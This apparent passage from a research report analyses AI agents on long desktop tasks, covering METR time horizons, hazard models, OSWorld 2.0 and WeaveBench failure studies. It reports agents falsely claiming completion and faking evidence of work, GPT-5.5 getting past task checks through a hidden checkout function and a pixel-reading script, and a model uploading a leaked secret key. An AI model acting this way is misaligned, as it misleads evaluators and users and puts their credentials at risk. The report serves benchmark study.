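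Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks (ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop). The repeated actions in ComponentBench resemble self-conditioning, but an agent may repeat an action just because it fails to generate an alternative. Self-conditioning may matter less for current agents if they reason before most actions.

### Measuring length in human time

Steps are hard to compare between tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* works like this:

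1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, normally six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
4. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

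P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.8, an agent should complete 64% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *s*:

*h* × (1/*s* − 1)^(1/β)

The horizon isn't the time the agent spends working. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also counts only coherent work that can't be trivially split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. By that rule, the "breadth" method of Wang and colleagues, which joins separate tasks, gives the agent more to do without creating a longer task.

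### Recent horizons and the lag in computer use

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and the model was close to solving all of it. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

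In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

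The exact time horizons depend heavily on the tasks and the human completion times. After METR enlarged its set of tasks, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that if the human times were all too high or too low by about as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more certain than any one horizon.

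Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, but the gaps show the risk of applying horizons from tidy tasks to messier work.

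METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Time horizons followed broadly similar trends, but a preliminary estimate put the horizon for computer use, measured on OSWorld, at roughly a hundredth of those in other fields. The horizon for software was about an hour and a half at the time. METR cautions that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

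Errors building up over a long run can't explain much of that lag. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, most of the original OSWorld tasks take people only a few minutes and fewer than ten steps, and success often depends on interpreting ambiguous instructions. Agents in 2025 were failing short tasks, so poor grounding and unclear instructions are more likely causes.

Agents have since passed 80% on those tasks, which are now too easy to measure the horizon. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the best listed strict completion rate is 41.7%. That suggests a horizon of very roughly an hour for long desktop tasks, compared with about a week on METR's mostly software-related tasks. The comparison involves different models, and strict completion is a demanding measure, but computer use still seems well behind.

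### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. This chance of failing next, among runs that haven't yet failed, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls as radioactive atoms decay:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The horizon *h* is then a half-life. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has a 12.5% chance. Ord reasons that a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, so this is the *p*ᴴ model with human minutes in place of steps. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, for the same reason that 99% accuracy per step gives even odds of completing 69 steps.

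If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a quarter to a sixth in METR's data. Agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than they would under a constant hazard.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal after METR's data turned out to fit a Weibull curve better:

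P(success) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*)

Here *c* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If both had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

| Curve | Success at a tenth of the horizon | Success at four times the horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon |
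|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93% | 6% | 1/69 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 84% | 20% | About 1/1,160 |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 86% | 25% | About 1/310 |

*Calculated from the formulas, with example values for* k *and β.*

The Weibull curve and METR's curve are hard to tell apart near the 50% horizon but differ greatly at 99% reliability. Ord reports that, in the fits to METR's data, the 99% horizon was 20 times shorter with the Weibull curve than with METR's. These data are not yet enough to determine how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

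It is also hard to conclude that the hazard falls during a task, because the hazard across a mix of tasks can fall even when each task's hazard is constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of nine hours. Runs on the harder tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that last are mostly on the easier ones. Across both kinds, 29% of runs fail in the first hour, but only 8% of the remaining runs fail in the ninth. Someone who saw only the combined curve might conclude that agents become more reliable as they go.

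METR's results show that GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had a 50% chance of success, six independent runs of a task would all give the same result only about 3% of the time.

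The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

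Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone can't show how the hazard changes within a task. If β is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling slightly, constant or rising, depending on how tasks differ from one another. Zhao shows that repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. If it rises, the two short runs carry less risk, because the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first.

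If the hazard is constant within each task, the horizon at which all four runs succeed should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which found that this horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, that corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises during the task.

In Zhao's own analysis, no model's results clearly pointed to a falling hazard, and those of five leading models in METR's original data pointed to a rising one. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, for example that a one-hour task carries the same risk as the first hour of a longer one. A high *k* could also just mean that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for AI.

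Better evidence would come from running the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total. They found that the hazard, or risk of a new error, rose during the run for models without reasoning. On a real computer, the hazard could fall at first as the agent learns where everything is. A constant hazard is still a reasonable first guess for tasks near the 50% horizon, but not for much shorter or longer ones.

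### What a count of steps leaves out

**Steps differ in difficulty.** Suppose an agent has 99.99% accuracy on each of a task's 299 easy steps and 60% on its one hard step. It completes the task 58% of the time. Adding 300 more easy steps lowers this only to 57%, because nearly all the risk is in the hard step. Someone who knew only the 58% figure and assumed that all steps were equally hard would predict 34%. Agents that fail at one difficult control, such as the two-handled sliders in ComponentBench, need practice with that control rather than help with long tasks.

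Batching changes the count without changing the work. In the *OSWorld 2.0* comparison described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 could make either one tool call per step or several. Applying *p*ᴴ to its average run gives three different figures for its accuracy:

| Setting | What counts as a step | Average count | Strict completion | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | A call | 318 | 13.9% | 99.4% |
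| Several calls at a time | A call | 597 | 18.2% | 99.7% |
| Several calls at a time | A turn | 161 | 18.2% | 98.9% |

Whether batching made the model more or less accurate depends on which of the two counts is used. None of the three figures is a fixed property of the model, so accuracy per step can be compared only between tests that define a step the same way. Batching also delays feedback, because the agent may make several more calls before it sees that the first one went wrong.

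A larger step budget helps only if the agent notices its mistakes. Suppose an agent with 99% accuracy attempts a 300-step task, and each repair takes ten extra steps and causes no new errors.

| Step budget | Agent that notices no errors | Agent that repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 5% |
| 330 | 5% | 53% |
| 400 | 5% | 74% |

The second agent's ability to repair errors doesn't help when it has no spare steps, but 100 spare steps give it nearly the full benefit. The first agent gains nothing from spare steps, because it treats the task as finished after 300 steps. If raising the step budget doesn't improve results, a tester can therefore conclude only that the agent didn't use the extra steps successfully, not that it already had enough to repair its mistakes.

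Extra steps also take longer the later they come. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), which recorded how people do all 369 of the original OSWorld tasks, found that calls to the model for planning and reflection took up 75% to 94% of an agent's running time. These calls became slower as a run went on, so steps spent fixing errors late in a run are among its slowest.

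## Keeping track of the task in hours-long work

Spare steps help an agent repair its mistakes only if it still knows what the finished work should contain. The agent that skipped the travel row had lost track of that, and extra steps alone wouldn't have fixed it. Two-minute tests rarely show this failure because the agent has so little to remember. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, are long enough to show it.

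### From two minutes to 1.6 hours

The original benchmark, OSWorld 1.0, puts an agent on a real desktop with ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the mail program Thunderbird. Agents complete most of its short tasks. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark.

| | OSWorld 1.0 | OSWorld 2.0 |
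|---|---|---|
| Median time for a person | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
| Agent's steps per task | About 30 | More than 250 |
| Applications and services per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Scoring | Pass or fail | Strict completion and a partial score, from about 27 checks per task |
| New information that arrives midway | No | In 10 of 108 tasks |
| A simulated user who answers questions | No | Yes |

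The tasks are longer because their steps depend on one another. The designers ruled out tasks that were long only because they repeated an action or joined unrelated jobs. An agent needs facts from files, messages, websites and old records, and the instruction often omits their location.

The designers built and host their own imitation websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so they can start every run from the same state and send the agent new messages while it works. In some tasks a document is missing or two records conflict, and the agent should ask the user. A language model plays the user and answers only from facts the designers gave it.

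Scripts run most of the checks on the final state. A language model does the rest, such as judging whether an edited image looks right, and these checks account for 11.5% of the total score.

The human times are estimates. Two annotators each gave a time range for every task, and the designers took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator said 10 to 30 minutes and the other said 30 to 60, the task would count as √(20 × 45) = 30 minutes.

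### The first results

Claude Opus 4.8 with several tool calls per step did best in the first tests, with a strict completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% and 49.5%. Strict completion is the right figure to compare with OSWorld-Verified, which grades each task as a pass or a fail. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on those short tasks and 20.6% on the long ones.

A partial score of 54.8% could give the impression that the agent nearly finished most tasks. But each completed task contributes 100%, so the average on the tasks it failed was only

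(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

Many of the failed runs were therefore well short of completion, not one check away from it.

The two scores can also move in opposite directions. In the results Steel.dev lists for Claude Sonnet 4.6, going from medium to maximum reasoning raised the partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered strict completion from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

Strict completion fell as tasks got longer:

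| Time a person needs | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No model completed any of the longest tasks, but there were only 17 of them. A model with a true success rate of 16% would fail all 17 about one time in twenty. A rate that high is less likely given that all four models failed every task, but they faced the same tasks, and some of those may be hard for reasons other than length.

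The analysis did not include Opus 4.8, and newer models may do better. Their overall scores don't show whether they do, because the longest tasks make up only 16% of the benchmark. A model could complete 41.7% of all tasks without finishing any of the longest ones.

Short tasks weren't reliably easy for agents either. *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as easy for people if it takes them under 30 minutes, and as easy for agents if five models average a partial score above 70%. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for agents (an average partial score below 30%). Examples include closing a moving pop-up and checking an edited video by eye, which people do with little effort.

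That 11.1% is a single task, because the published percentages imply that only nine tasks were easy for people. The standard for counting a task as easy for agents was also high. A task that three models completed perfectly and two failed completely would average 60% and count as medium. The result for long tasks is based on more data. Of the 38 tasks that take a person more than two hours, 29 were hard for agents.

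### Scores since June

Newer models score much higher, but developers have tested them under different conditions. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a partial score of 77.9% and strict completion of 41.7%, averaged over five runs. Anthropic used the benchmark's August release with the designers' later corrections, plus fixes to the set-up and grading that it had reported to the designers. OpenAI reports only a partial score for GPT-6 Astra, on the subset of tasks that work without internet access.

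| Model or agent | Partial score | Strict completion | Tasks and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release with further fixes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | August release with further fixes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% | August release with further fixes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | August release, offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | – | August release, offline subset |
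| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | August release, offline subset |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | – | August release, offline subset |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release, Meta's harness |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular's own test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release |

*Compare scores only within one column and one set of conditions. A dash means that the sources list no strict figure.*

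Claude Opus 5 was tested under two sets of conditions, which allows a rough comparison between the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points above Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests, and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 points above it on the offline subset, so the two leaders are probably about level on partial score. Fable 5.1's result may be slightly low, because any task in which its safety filters intervened scored zero.

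Changes to the test can affect scores as much as changes to the model. Opus 5's partial score was 70.6% in its own system card and 75.4% when Anthropic reran it with the later fixes to the test. This 4.8-point gain is almost twice Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5.

Ranking agents by partial score can also mislead users who need finished work. Simular's agent Sai has a partial score about 6 points higher than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, but it completed fewer tasks.

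These may not be the best agents available. In late November 2026, Steel.dev listed no *OSWorld 2.0* scores for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, any of which could help with long desktop tasks.

### Handled, blocked or untested

The exposure labels mentioned earlier separate failing at a challenge from never reaching it. *OSWorld 2.0* gives each run one of three labels for every challenge in the task:

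- **Handled:** the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, possibly by a legitimate workaround.
- **Blocked:** the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason or found a shortcut past it.

A successful run can leave the intended skill untested. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to play the dinosaur game built into Chrome, which tests whether an agent can react to a moving picture. It passed by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so the run did not test its own reactions.

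An agent can also handle a challenge and still lose points. In a visa application, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000. It asked the user, received a corrected certificate and submitted the form. The remaining lost points came from a fault in the checker.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes from these labels that agents are weakest at four challenges, all of which involve finding out or keeping track of the task state.

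| Challenge | What the agent must do | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Find a fact that neither the instruction nor any obvious source gives | 43 | 50.4% / 18.6% | 47.3% / 14.0% |
| Many items | Keep a large set of rows, records or events correct | 43 | 52.5% / 11.6% | 50.6% / 14.0% |
| Conflicting sources | Decide which of several contradictory facts applies | 39 | 48.0% / 15.4% | 51.4% / 20.5% |
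| Changing conditions | Revise the work when a message changes the task | 10 | 45.1% / 30.0% | 46.2% / 30.0% |
| All tasks | | 108 | 49.1% / 13.9% | 49.5% / 13.0% |

*Partial score / strict completion.*

The raw scores don't show the same pattern. Both models scored close to their overall averages on tasks with these challenges, and they completed a larger share of the tasks with changing conditions than of the whole benchmark. Their partial scores were lower on tasks that require following a tutorial (43.2% for Opus 4.7 and 37.5% for GPT-5.5).

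Raw scores are a poor guide here because the average task combines 2.7 challenges, so failing a difficult video edit also lowers the score for any other challenge in that task. The labels are meant to correct for this, but they depend on someone's judgement about why a run failed, which was the less reliable kind of judgement in Dong and colleagues' study.

A matched pair of tasks would give clearer evidence. The reimbursement task, for example, requires an employee number that appears only in an old report. Testers could run the task once as it is and once with the number in the instruction. If success rose when the number was supplied, finding it was part of the problem.

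### A reimbursement claim over 493 steps

The reimbursement task shows how far apart reading a fact and using it can be. The user has attended the NeurIPS conference, given a talk at Stanford and wants the costs back. *OSWorld 2.0* traces one run through five applications:

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 9 | Reads in the policy guide that conference airfare has the account code 10120 and subsistence has 10148 |
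| 97 and 102 | Opens the receipts for two Airbnb stays, in San Diego and Menlo Park |
| 139 | Finds the employee number and cost centre in an earlier expense report |
| 249 | Filters the bank's transactions to check the flights and stays |
| 274 | Runs a script that builds three documents of evidence |
| 290 | Begins the new expense form |
| 492 | Submits the claim |

The agent had read the account codes 281 steps before it started the form. It also had to take the right figure from each receipt. The Menlo Park receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The correct amount is the total, $2,353.99, but the other figures also look plausible.

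The agent submitted the claim with verified amounts and all three documents attached. But it gave the wrong location for a daily allowance, and the documents were missing some images. The run earned a partial score of 76% and failed under strict completion.

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes such errors to forgetting, because agents often keep early findings only in their reasoning or in a compressed history. That is plausible, but you can't tell from the finished form whether the agent forgot the allowance rule or misunderstood it when first reading it. A tester could check whether the rule was still in the model's history when it filled in that field. If it was missing, the agent had forgotten it; otherwise, the agent overlooked or misread it.

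The step budget may also have contributed. The agent submitted at step 492 of 500, so it had almost no steps left to check the claim against the policy.

### A purchase order whose rules change

In the reimbursement run, the agent got the allowance wrong even though the rule was available from the start. In the purchase-order task, information can be correct when the agent reads it and wrong an hour later.

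The user is an accountant with a form full of purchase requests. A manager has posted the rules for approving them in a team chat, including budget limits and approved suppliers. While the agent is reading other messages, the manager makes an exception for a camera that the marketing team wants. Later, the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes its approved supplier to CenTech Solutions.

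Suppose the limit applies to each item and the form contains these three requests:

| Request | Under the original rules | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| $900 monitor from the old supplier | Approve | Reject |
| $1,500 workstation from CenTech | Reject | Approve |
| $2,500 server from CenTech | Reject | Reject |

An agent will get the first two rows wrong if it never opens the new message, or if it reads the message but applies it only to the rows it hasn't reached yet. To get them right, the agent has to revisit its earlier decisions and work out which ones depended on the old rule.

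To avoid this failure, the agent has to check the chat again, at least when a notification appears and once more before it finishes. Reading the chat more carefully at the start can't help, because the message doesn't exist yet.

The models failed this task in different ways. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it missed a late approval for Salesforce software, altered a protected row and included rejected requests in its log. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the same approval. GPT-5.5's overwritten row, described earlier, was a file-editing error that would have been wrong even if the rules had never changed. A single score for "changing conditions" therefore combines errors caused by outdated information with other errors.

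### A pop-up that moves before the click arrives

Another *OSWorld 2.0* task also changes while the agent works, but remembering more wouldn't help. The agent has to book a suite at a Paris hotel while an advertisement drifts across the search results. It correctly locates the advertisement's "Close" button in a screenshot, but the advertisement has moved by the time the agent clicks there.

This is a timing failure. If the button moves at 100 pixels per second and the agent takes five seconds to respond, the click misses by 500 pixels. More reasoning could make the problem worse by adding delay. A faster response would help, as would a single action that finds the button and immediately clicks it.

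*OSWorld 2.0* describes some tasks of this kind as impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots, but Claude Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement and reached the checkout. GPT-5.5 completed the booking by reading the website's code and calling a hidden checkout function with the browser's login details. That run earned full marks, but it didn't show that GPT-5.5 could click a moving button.

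### Checking the finished work

Agents often declare a task finished when it isn't. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour of four models, and people then verified the labels. "Premature stop or false done" applied to 83% of GPT-5.5's own runs and 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's, though this broad label includes stopping without enough checking.

The step or time limit substantially held back only one of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, compared with 26 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's strict completion rate also stayed at about 13% to 14% whether the budget was 150, 300 or 500 steps, much like the earlier example of an agent that notices no errors.

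Verification made up 9.8% of agents' activity, about as much as carrying out the work (10.1%). Recovering from errors and repairing them together made up less than 7% for every model. *OSWorld 2.0* predicts large gains from more self-repair but does not test this experimentally. The low figure could also mean that the checks seldom found anything to repair, in which case the checks would have to improve first.

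In one run, the agent had to black out every spider in a video game clip and change nothing else. It confirmed that the new video had the right length and number of frames. But about eight and a half seconds in, the spider was on the left of the picture and the black box was on the right. The agent had checked properties that were easy to measure, but not whether the spiders were covered, which was what the user cared about. The run earned a partial score of 69%.

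A checker can miss the same kind of mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to upload a machine-learning project to GitLab, a site for sharing code. It found a secret access key in one of the files, uploaded the file anyway and confirmed that the project was there. The run earned full marks because the benchmark tests for leaked keys in a separate safety check that doesn't affect the score.

The result of a review also depends on what the agent compares its work with. In the invoice task, an agent could check the spreadsheet against its own notes, which might mark travel as done. If that note is wrong, the review will repeat the mistake. The agent would catch the error if it reopened the spending rule and compared it with each row in the spreadsheet, though this would take a few more steps.

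### Summaries, notes and checklists

To check its work well at the end, the agent still has to remember what to check. In a run of several hundred steps, what it remembers depends on what the harness keeps.

| Method | What the agent keeps in the invoice task | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | The complete text of the spending rule | The history becomes too long, or the agent overlooks the rule in it |
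| Repeated summaries | "Read the rule and converted the totals" | The summary leaves out "two thirds" |
| Searchable notes | The rule in a note, with old messages available to search | The agent doesn't realise that it needs to search |
| Checklist shown at every turn | "Travel: 300, not yet checked against the rule" | The agent forgets to update the list |

Repeated summaries are risky because each one is based on the previous one, so the small chance of losing a detail each time adds up, as errors do over a long task.

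OpenAI introduced an experimental option in Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when its context window, the text it can consider at one time, fills up. The model can also search earlier windows for a requirement or result that is missing from the notes. OpenAI planned to make this option the default for Astra.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare Astra using notes with Astra using summaries. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on *OSWorld 2.0*, but this doesn't show that notes help, because the two models were also trained differently. The closest evidence, from experiments described earlier, is mixed. AGENT-NEXUS, which stores results outside the phone agent, improved success on composite tasks, but it also divided the tasks into smaller parts. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting old turns made some models less likely to repeat their errors, so keeping everything isn't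 always best.

The newest models are already much better at finding a fact in a long text. In an OpenAI test using texts of about 500,000 to a million tokens that contain eight similar items, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test specifies what to look for, whereas an agent filling in a purchase order has to recognise, without being told, that a message from 200 steps ago affects the current row.

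Notes can also go out of date. In the purchase-order task, a search for "hardware limit" might return both $1,000 and $2,000. If the agent recorded when it received each rule and which rows relied on that rule, it would know which decisions to revisit when the limit changed.

A tester could measure what a memory method contributes by running one model on the same tasks with the same step limit and changing only that method. For every fact the agent failed to use, the tester would record whether it was still in the context window at the time. Better notes can help with facts that had left the window, but not with facts that were still there and went unused.

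Such a test would need several runs per task. Suppose that notes turned 12 of the 108 tasks from failures into successes and 7 from successes into failures. The success rate would rise by almost 5 percentage points, but McNemar's test statistic would be 25/19 ≈ 1.3, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

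## What examined failures show about causes

Testing an agent with and without notes can show whether notes help, but to find out what went wrong in the runs that still fail, someone has to read them. Several teams published analyses of this kind in 2026, and they disagree about the most common cause of failure.

### Four sets of failed runs

The audit of 150 failure verdicts by Dong and colleagues, described earlier, used 57 runs from OSWorld and 93 from four web benchmarks. Besides the two AI judges, two groups of people independently labelled 104 of the runs. The team assigned causes only to the 122 runs it judged to be genuine failures.

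Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, had people label 204 failed OSWorld runs, 144 of them by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, examined 619 failures by six agents on workflows that join several desktop tasks. The team knew the correct value at every stage of these workflows, so a program could find where a run first went wrong. People then checked the step and the type of error.

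In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,735 failures from three models into five families. All 114 tasks need both the screen and the command line. The failures come from 2,209 trials, including repeats of the same tasks at different reasoning settings.

| Study | Most common causes | Execution errors | Agreement on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Checking and feedback 39.3%, planning 35.2% | 13.9% | Kappa of 0.41 between AI judges |
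| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning and control 53.9%, perception 17.6% | 12.3% | 94.6% between people, before discussion |
| Hu, Li and colleagues | Planning and perception 57.3%, stopping wrongly 23.5% | 19.1% | – |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | False evidence of completion 35.2%, lapses over long runs 30.4% | Visual errors under 4% | – |

*A dash means no comparable figure. The categories in one column do not match exactly.*

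Raw agreement includes agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for, but the 94.6% still corresponds to a kappa of about 0.92. The people in that study appear to have started from a machine's proposed diagnosis, which could have made their answers more alike. They can't simply have copied it, because AI diagnoses of the Claude runs matched the final category only 44% to 61% of the time. The AI diagnoses got both the detailed cause and the exact step right in at most 19.4% of cases.

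Zhang and colleagues also let an AI model invent its own categories as it read the runs one by one. They did this with the runs in four different orders, and the four lists had no category names in common. The longest list had 40 categories after 144 runs and was still growing. Some categories had different names but similar meanings, but an AI-made list of causes still depends on which failures the model sees first.

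### Wrong verdicts in both directions

Of the 23 wrong verdicts in Dong and colleagues' audit, 16 came from the checker rejecting acceptable work and 7 from broken tasks. Another 5 runs were unclear. The audit covered 150 runs, so the true share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. On WebArena, where the checker rejected valid answers, 5 of the 23 WebArena verdicts were wrong, compared with none of the 24 on WorkArena.

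Without screenshots, the two AI judges in the audit changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts. One caught 8 cases of wrongly rejected work instead of 14, and the other caught 6 instead of 10.

Among the 122 genuine failures, 48 involved checking and feedback, 43 planning and 17 execution. The most common specific failure, seen in 36 runs, was repeating an action that changed nothing. In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page showed "No Results". The team counted repetition as a planning failure if the agent couldn't come up with another approach, and as a feedback failure if it had a workable plan but didn't notice that the action had no effect. This distinction is hard to draw from a transcript, and moving just three of the 36 runs from feedback to planning would make planning the most common cause.

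The low count for execution is more reliable, but it may be somewhat too low. The slider and drag-and-drop tests showed that an agent that misses a control often ends up repeating itself, so some of the 36 runs may have begun with a missed click.

The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how many recorded successes were wrong. *WeaveBench* gives some idea by comparing two ways of judging the same tasks. Its AI judge checks the files, the screenshots and the record of actions, and gives zero to any run in which the agent faked evidence that it had done the work. GPT-5.5 passed 33.3% of tasks under this judge, compared with 53.5% under a judge that checked only the finished files.

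This rule partly explains why false evidence tops the list. The 20-point difference amounts to about 30% of GPT-5.5's failures, and those runs would have passed a test that checked only the result. An agent might present false evidence after a bad tool call, a bad plan or a forgotten requirement, and the label doesn't show which. The original cause of about a third of the failures in *WeaveBench* is therefore unknown.

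Stopping too early accounted for 18.0% of the failures, and work that was close but not precise enough for 16.9%. The team also read 39 runs by hand and found three main patterns: false evidence (33.7%), lapses in checking the work before finishing (27.9%), and poor planning or choice of tools (25.7%). In the last group, agents often relied on shell commands and left the screen tools unused. These percentages don't match whole numbers of runs out of 39, so they probably involve some weighting. The team chose the 39 runs to represent the main types of failure, so they don't reliably show how common each type is.

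Visual errors may matter more than the 4% figure suggests. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue elsewhere that the screen is what holds agents back, citing low pass rates in the two most visual kinds of work, which were the lowest of all. But GPT-5.5 did better in those two (33.3% in 3D work and 40.0% in design) than in web development (21.4%).

### Judging steps instead of whole runs

People agree more readily on narrower questions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, most of which depend on earlier ones. For each step of recorded runs, annotators marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Two independent annotators agreed almost perfectly on which subgoal the agent was working on (a kappa of 0.99) and on completion (0.94), and nearly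 as well on progress (0.87) and feasibility (0.85).

An AI judge then scored 14 models in the same way. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks, which the paper's summary compares with 83.4% on OSWorld. But 83.4% is the OSWorld score listed earlier for Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest result on *OSWorld-Pro*, 77.7%. That model's score therefore dropped by 5.7 points. OSWorld also scores tasks differently, by checking the final state of the computer rather than each subgoal.

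Click errors were mainly a problem for weaker models. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks and 41.9% of Kimi K3's advanced a subgoal, compared with 89.0% of Opus 5's. In one run, MiniMax M3 tried to close a window and missed the button. Opus 5's most visible weakness was wasted steps. It once took 59 steps that were unrelated to the subgoal.

These percentages are less reliable than the completion scores. The AI judge agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal was complete, close to the 95.6% for a second person, but it was much worse at judging whether a single step made progress. A click can also fail to make progress because the agent chose the wrong button, even if it clicked that button accurately.

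### Tasks that users bring themselves

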